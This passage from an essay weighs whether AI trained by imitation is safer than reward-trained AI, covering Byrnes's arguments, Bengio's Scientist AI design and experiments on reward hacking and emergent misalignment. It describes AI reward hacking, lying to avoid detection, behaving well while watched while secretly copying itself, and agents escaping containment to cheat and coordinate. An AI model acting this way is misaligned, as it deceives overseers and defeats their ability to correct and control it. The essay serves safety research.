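Byrnes wrote his February and March posts before any of these results, but his earlier remarks suggest two replies he could make to the autumn proofs. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, he allowed that a language model might come up with an important new mathematical concept. But he thought it couldn't keep that concept, work with it for months and build a field on it with its weights frozen. A proof of an old conjecture, however difficult, doesn't contradict that claim. He had also objected that an earlier AI system for mathematics relied on a proof checker, whereas people did mathematics for centuries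 without one.

The proofs are evidence against another claim he made to Liron, that language models struggle more the further they get from anything people have done. He said they succeed on Olympiad problems because tens of thousands of such problems have been published, and these use a limited number of techniques. Liron objected that every proof uses the same few rules of inference, so almost anything could count as similar to the training data. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis strengthens this objection. If even that proof was similar enough to existing mathematics for an imitator to find, then saying that imitators are limited to similar problems doesn't rule out much.

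Gowers had a different reason for thinking that people still had an advantage. He argued that models work so much faster than people that, if they were better at every part of mathematics, they would already have produced a huge number of results. By late November, they were closer to doing so. VentureBeat describes ten days that included the Riemann proof, proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty, and a steady stream of smaller results, some from a 16-year-old running her own AI system on a laptop.

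Progress was more uneven outside mathematics. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that AI models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. One likely reason is that new training methods are hard to test. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, but to judge a training method, researchers have to train models with it and compare the results, which may be noisy. This would make it harder for a model both to learn from reward and to choose among its own ideas. The failure is therefore no stronger evidence against imitation than the proofs are for it.

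## What learning without rewards would mean for the safety of AI

Byrnes expects that an AI which searches for ways to get what it wants will be ruthless, willing to lie, steal or kill whenever that helps. He thinks an AI that only imitated people would be much safer, because most people aren't ruthless.

### How a harmless goal becomes a dangerous one

An RL algorithm looks for whatever earns reward, including things the programmer never considered. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes mentions a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game indefinitely. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

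Pausing a game hurts nobody, but Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that a more capable AI would treat people the way this one treated the game. For example, a programmer might write a reward that rises with the probability that the user is happy, and drugging the user by force could be the surest way to raise it. Similarly, an AI can be penalized only for lies that someone detects, so the penalty teaches it not to get caught.

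Programmers usually fix such problems by noticing the bad behaviour, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes thinks this will work until an AI can plan around it, for example by behaving well while anyone is watching and secretly copying itself to other computers.

In Byrnes's theory, people learn from reward too, and most of them aren't ruthless. He attributes this to social instincts, which make kindness and fitting in feel good in themselves. He imagines someone without these instincts watching a man queue for ice cream. This person would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but would feel no urge to copy the man and no concern for him. Byrnes expects an RL agent to see people this way unless its reward includes something like social instincts, and he says nobody knows how to write such a reward. His argument is therefore about the rewards people can write today, and it doesn't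 show that every mind trained by reward must be ruthless.

### What an imitator inherits

Byrnes accepts that language models are mostly as nice as they seem, because they learn from internet text, where people who are nice are rarely plotting harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a base model's answers are sincerely helpful, 1% are helpful only until there is a chance to do harm, and 39% are rude or useless. RLHF removes the rude and useless answers. Raters can't tell the other two kinds apart, so their ratio stays at 60 to 1, and about 98% of the remaining answers are sincere.

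RLVR rewards success however the model achieves it. If cheating sometimes works, training makes cheating more common. Byrnes describes this as gaining competence by giving up some safety, and he doesn't know whether developers can eliminate the loss.

Some evidence suggests that training with rewards is already making AI less safe. Byrnes cites users' reports that models trained with RLVR lie and cheat more than earlier ones, and he notes that some early training environments had bugs that let models succeed by cheating. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, describes more serious incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had set. But today's leading systems learn from both imitation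 and reward, so the incidents alone don't show which caused them.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found a milder problem in a controlled experiment, described in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only its final answers. They then cut its written reasoning short at different points to see whether its answers changed. On 19 of the 40 kinds of puzzle, the reasoning mattered less to the answer after training than before.

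People check on models partly by reading their reasoning, so this would make misbehaviour harder to catch, though it isn't misbehaviour itself. Adding a reward for reasoning that the answer depended on largely fixed the problem without reducing accuracy. Imitating a few good worked solutions before RL also helped. The original reward had measured too little, and improving it worked about as well as relying less on reward.

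### Rewards that are unsafe to maximise

Silver and Sutton have suggested a way to keep reward in line with what people want. A neural network would build the reward from measurements of the world that suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fit, it might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The mixture would then change depending on how satisfied the user was. Silver thinks this could prevent the classic disaster in which an AI covers the world with paperclips, because people would become distressed and the reward would change.

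Byrnes objects that every available mixture of rewards is dangerous if an agent maximises it. An agent rewarded for steps and heart rate might force the user to exercise all day. If the reward also penalised signs of distress, the agent would have a reason to suppress them. Switching between rewards doesn't help if all of them are unsafe. Rewards that cover only the next hour might be safer, but the agent would then lack the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

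He makes a similar objection to LeCun's design. Its intrinsic cost is fixed, but a planner will look for the situation that minimizes that cost, whether or not the designers would like the result. The agent also relies on a critic to estimate future costs, and those estimates can be wrong in new situations.

Byrnes compares this to a person whose learned values lead them to refuse an addictive drug, even though it would bring a large reward. Refusing is wise for the person, but programmers who had relied on the reward to control an agent would find that something else was guiding it. The example also weakens the claim that a reward learner will exploit every flaw in its reward, since an agent that values its work may not want to tamper with the signal that taught it to value that work. However, its goals also become harder to predict from the reward.

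### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and Mindermann (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose an AI that avoids having goals at all. Their "Scientist AI" would estimate what is true, help with research and check actions that other AIs propose. Bengio started a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

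*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in detail. The first step is to rewrite the training data so that measurements, proofs and the results of computer programs count as facts, while nearly everything else is recorded as something a particular person said. For each such claim, the system has to estimate the probability that it is true as part of explaining why the person said it.

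Suppose someone posts that a bridge is closed. Bridges like this one are closed 10% of the time. Someone would post the claim with probability 0.6 if the bridge were closed, and 0.05 if it were open. By Bayes' rule,

P(closed, given the post) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.57.

A base model trained on the post would learn what people write about bridges, whereas Scientist AI should learn how likely the bridge is to be closed. Similarly, Scientist AI should be able to learn from a liar's letters without learning to lie.

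The central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an answer of 0.05. For harder questions, a second model, the Explainer, suggests statements that bear on the answer, such as the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor estimates how likely these are to be true and uses them to reach its answer.

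Under a rule that Bengio and his colleagues call consequence-invariance, training must not favour one version of the Predictor over another because of what happens after people see its forecasts. The dataset therefore stays fixed during training. Developers may add later events to the data for the next training run, but they must not choose between saved versions by comparing how their published forecasts turned out.

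A separate program releases or withholds each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it isn't, then converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by at least a set amount, the program withholds it.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure would work, and a 30% chance of harm if the user learns this. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, answering would raise the log-odds of harm from −4.60 to −0.85. That increase exceeds a threshold of 1, so the user would get no answer.

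### How strong the safety argument is

The main mathematical result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Before any training, the possible Predictors can be sorted into groups whose members have similar overall error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

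The proof takes only a few lines once one assumes that C exists, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harm, and R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors.

They illustrate this with a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to miss the danger 100 times per user. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

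They add that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the result depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If a single false belief about depression caused all 10,000 errors, and 1% of Predictors held it, the share would be 1%. Networks often make related mistakes for a common reason, so this seems to be the weakest point in the argument.

Canada is also providing the project with 150 million Canadian dollars, and Germany has promised it €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. But the 2026 paper gives only requirements for rewriting the data, not a finished algorithm, and it leaves experimental tests of its main assumptions for later.

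### Predicting what people will approve of

A less developed proposal would produce an agent without training it on rewards. Developers would train a model to predict text and then to answer questions. They would describe a situation and the user's goals to the model and ask it which action is best. The model should name the action that people would consider best in hindsight, and a program would carry it out.

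Suppose the user wants people to be happier, and a brain scanner measures happiness. An agent rewarded for high readings has a reason to tamper with the scanner, whereas one that predicts what people would approve of in hindsight should expect them to condemn the tampering once they find out. To go beyond what people know, the second agent would also learn from questions that nobody could answer until later events settled them. It would need better methods than developers now have for studying a particular task while working on it, and for learning permanently from experience.

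The obvious danger is that an action can change what people approve of. If the agent could harm the user and persuade them that it had done the right thing, "harm the user" might be a correct prediction of the action they would later approve of.

The proposed remedy is to add training examples in which the honest choice is the right answer, such as a text game that the agent could win fairly or by exploiting a bug. Several earlier versions of the model, and perhaps a person, would have to approve each new example, so that one faulty version couldn't corrupt the next. This would catch some errors, but versions that learned from similar data may well miss the same ones.

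The plan also brings back something close to reward, because people or earlier models would judge what the agent did, and the next version would learn to repeat the actions they approved. LawZero's rule would let developers record that people approved of an action, but not use that approval to train the Predictor to bring about more of it.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

Even a system that only makes forecasts can affect the world, because people act on its predictions. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if the published forecast is 20%. If the published forecast is 99%, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank has a 99% chance of failing. Both forecasts match the bank's actual chance of failing, but near-certain events are easier to predict. Under the loss used to train language models, the 20% forecast has an average loss of about 0.50, and the 99% forecast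 about 0.06. If developers rewarded a forecaster for low loss on its published forecasts, it could learn to cause bank runs.

LawZero's fixed dataset removes that incentive. When several forecasts would each come true if published, the program around the Predictor uses a written rule to pick one, such as the forecast that leads to the least harm. The choice still affects the bank, but people can inspect the rule.

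The formal definition of consequence-invariance doesn't exclude all steering. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that goes up or down by one at each step, where forecasts influence the direction. A Predictor that is itself consequence-invariant can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to treat −5 the same way. But it could steer the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

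It is also hard to test whether a model is trying to make its forecasts come true. The hindsight proposal includes a test in which the model has to say whether the next card put on the table will be a heart. If the model answers "yes", the tester will put down the queen of hearts, and if it answers "no", the tester will put down a random card from the pack. "Yes" is certain to be right and "no" is right 75% of the time, so a model that chooses the answer most likely to come true should say "yes".

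But a model with no such aim might say "yes" too. If it expects to answer "yes" with probability p, the chance of a heart is

p + (1 − p)/4,

which is more than half whenever p is above a third. A model with no idea what it will answer could therefore predict a heart without trying to influence anything.

### When a predictor acts like an agent

A model that predicts what a con artist will write next has to work out what would fool the victim. If a program then sends the predicted message, the victim may lose money, even if the model has no goal of deceiving anyone. Scientist AI reduces this risk by returning a probability instead of the message.

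Training might also produce a Predictor that pursues a hidden goal while giving accurate answers most of the time. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would need to make many coordinated errors, and that the Explainer's written reasoning should help people notice them. They accept that a network might have beliefs it never puts into words, and that their design only partly solves this.

Bad training data can cause broad misbehaviour even without rewards. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier experiment in which some of them trained a language model to imitate answers containing insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

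In new experiments, they tried to prevent this by mixing in good examples. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a harmful or otherwise misaligned answer when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

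They found the same pattern with code. A GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% good conversation misbehaved in less than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions. When the prompt asked for answers as Python code, the model misbehaved in 25% of them. Even another 10,000 examples of good conversation didn't completely remove the problem.

These experiments show that imitation can spread bad behaviour far beyond the examples, and that ordinary tests can miss it. They also give a reason to doubt that dangerous errors are independent, since one narrow set of examples affected answers on many subjects. But GPT-4o was already a trained assistant, so the experiments don't show what would happen to a model that had never received any reward. Scientist AI would record the insecure code as something somebody wrote, which might prevent the bad behaviour from spreading, though nobody has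 tested this.

Someone can turn an honest predictor into an agent by using it to choose actions. Researchers did this with V-JEPA 2, using its predictions to choose actions that would lead to the scene in a photograph. Suppose a company's program searches for the action most likely to make recorded sales reach a target. The predictor gives a better advert a 40% chance of success, a dishonest advert 55% and falsifying the records 99%. The program would therefore falsify the records, even though every forecast was honest.

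LawZero's safety check could block this if the designers had listed fraud as a harm. But Bengio and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse of the Predictor or agents that people build around it.

### Whether less reinforcement learning is safer

If two AIs were equally capable, the one trained with less RL might seem safer, because an RL system has to explore and its programmers may not foresee what it will find. Programmers can guess roughly how a base model will continue an ordinary news article, but they can't guess AlphaZero's next move, only that its moves will tend to win.

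Some researchers reply that "RL" covers too many different methods to settle the question. Suppose one robot gets a reward only for reaching the top of a mountain 15 kilometres away, while another gets a small reward for each well-placed step. If the first robot ever succeeds in simulation, it may have done so by exploiting a fault in the simulated physics that launches it through the air. The second also learns by RL, but it will probably walk, because rewarding each step leaves it far less freedom to find a strange solution. A third robot could learn to launch itself without any reward, by imitating the first.

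On this view, how much freedom training leaves the system matters more than what the training is called. Distant rewards, like reaching the mountain top, are also too rare to learn from without a lot of guidance, so the RL that works in practice leaves less freedom than one might expect. Others accept this but point out that a well-guided system can still surprise its makers. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned efficiently and found strategies its programmers couldn't have predicted.

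The formula for maximising reward with a penalty for leaving a default policy shows how much the strength of the training can matter. Suppose an imitator cheats once in a million attempts, and cheating earns 1 more unit of reward than honesty. If the penalty's weight, b, is 0.5, training raises the rate of cheating to about seven in a million. If b is 0.05, the rate rises to 99.8%. An imitator may therefore still cheat very rarely after a little RL on a flawed reward, but cheat almost every time after a lot of it.

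Using less RL probably makes an AI system safer when it gives the system less freedom to search for high scores on a flawed measure. This benefit is lost if developers restore that freedom in another way, such as by training the system to imitate an RL system or by placing a predictor in a planning loop.

### If the best systems need reward

Byrnes expects developers to move beyond imitation regardless of the risks. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that either language models will stay imitators and a different kind of AI will overtake them, or someone will change them to rely on searching for desired outcomes. He puts the market for AI that can found new sciences and industries at a quadrillion dollars.

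That figure is rhetorical, but companies would face real pressure to keep using reward, because one that gave it up could lose customers to a rival that kept it. The company would bear most of the cost of its caution, while everyone would benefit from avoiding a disaster.

Companies have commercial reasons to fix some reward hacking, since few customers want a programming assistant that fakes its test results. They have less reason to fix cheating that customers can't detect, which is the kind that worries Byrnes. One of his commenters thought language models trained with more RL could in principle go far beyond their training while keeping human-like goals. But the commenter expected developers to make them ruthless by accident unless the developers were careful or very lucky.

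A predictor could reduce the pressure by making reward-trained agents safer to use. Bengio and Mindermann want Scientist AI to estimate the harm from an agent's proposed actions and block those that are too risky. A company could then keep a capable agent under an independent check. But the check would sometimes block useful actions, so the company would be tempted to allow riskier ones. The predictor would also have to understand the plans of an agent that might be better at planning than anything in the predictor's training data.

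### Whether a system without reward could have wants or welfare

LawZero's *The Scientist AI* divides agency into the means to act, goal-directedness and intelligence, and aims for a system with a great deal of intelligence but little of the other two. The interviewer Wiblin compares such a system to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

Whether an AI that learns without rewards wants anything depends on what "wanting" means. If it means choosing actions for their results, a predictor alone wants nothing, but the same predictor might want something when it is part of a planning loop. If wanting requires values learned from reward, a robot that plans how to reach the scene shown in a photograph wants nothing, even if it keeps trying until it succeeds.

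An AI's welfare may also depend on whether it can feel pleasure and pain, which some theories tie to reward. Pleasure might be what it feels like when things go better than expected, or it might be a signal that marks outcomes as good and guides choice, which is close to Carruthers's account of valence. On such theories, a system with no reward or value signal in its learning or operation could feel neither pleasure nor pain.

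Other theories treat pain as a kind of sensation, or as any experience that someone dislikes for its own sake, whether or not they learn from it. These theories allow that a system trained without reward could suffer. The mice without dopamine still seemed to like food, which suggests that pleasure can occur without the brain's best-known reward signal. Still other theories hold that a life can go well or badly without any feelings, for instance because desires are satisfied or frustrated.

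A language model's descriptions of its own feelings are little help in determining whether it feels anything. A base model can describe a toothache convincingly whether or not it feels anything, because people have described toothaches. A reward number also can't be enough for pleasure by itself, because then a two-line program that kept adding 1 to its own score would feel pleasure.
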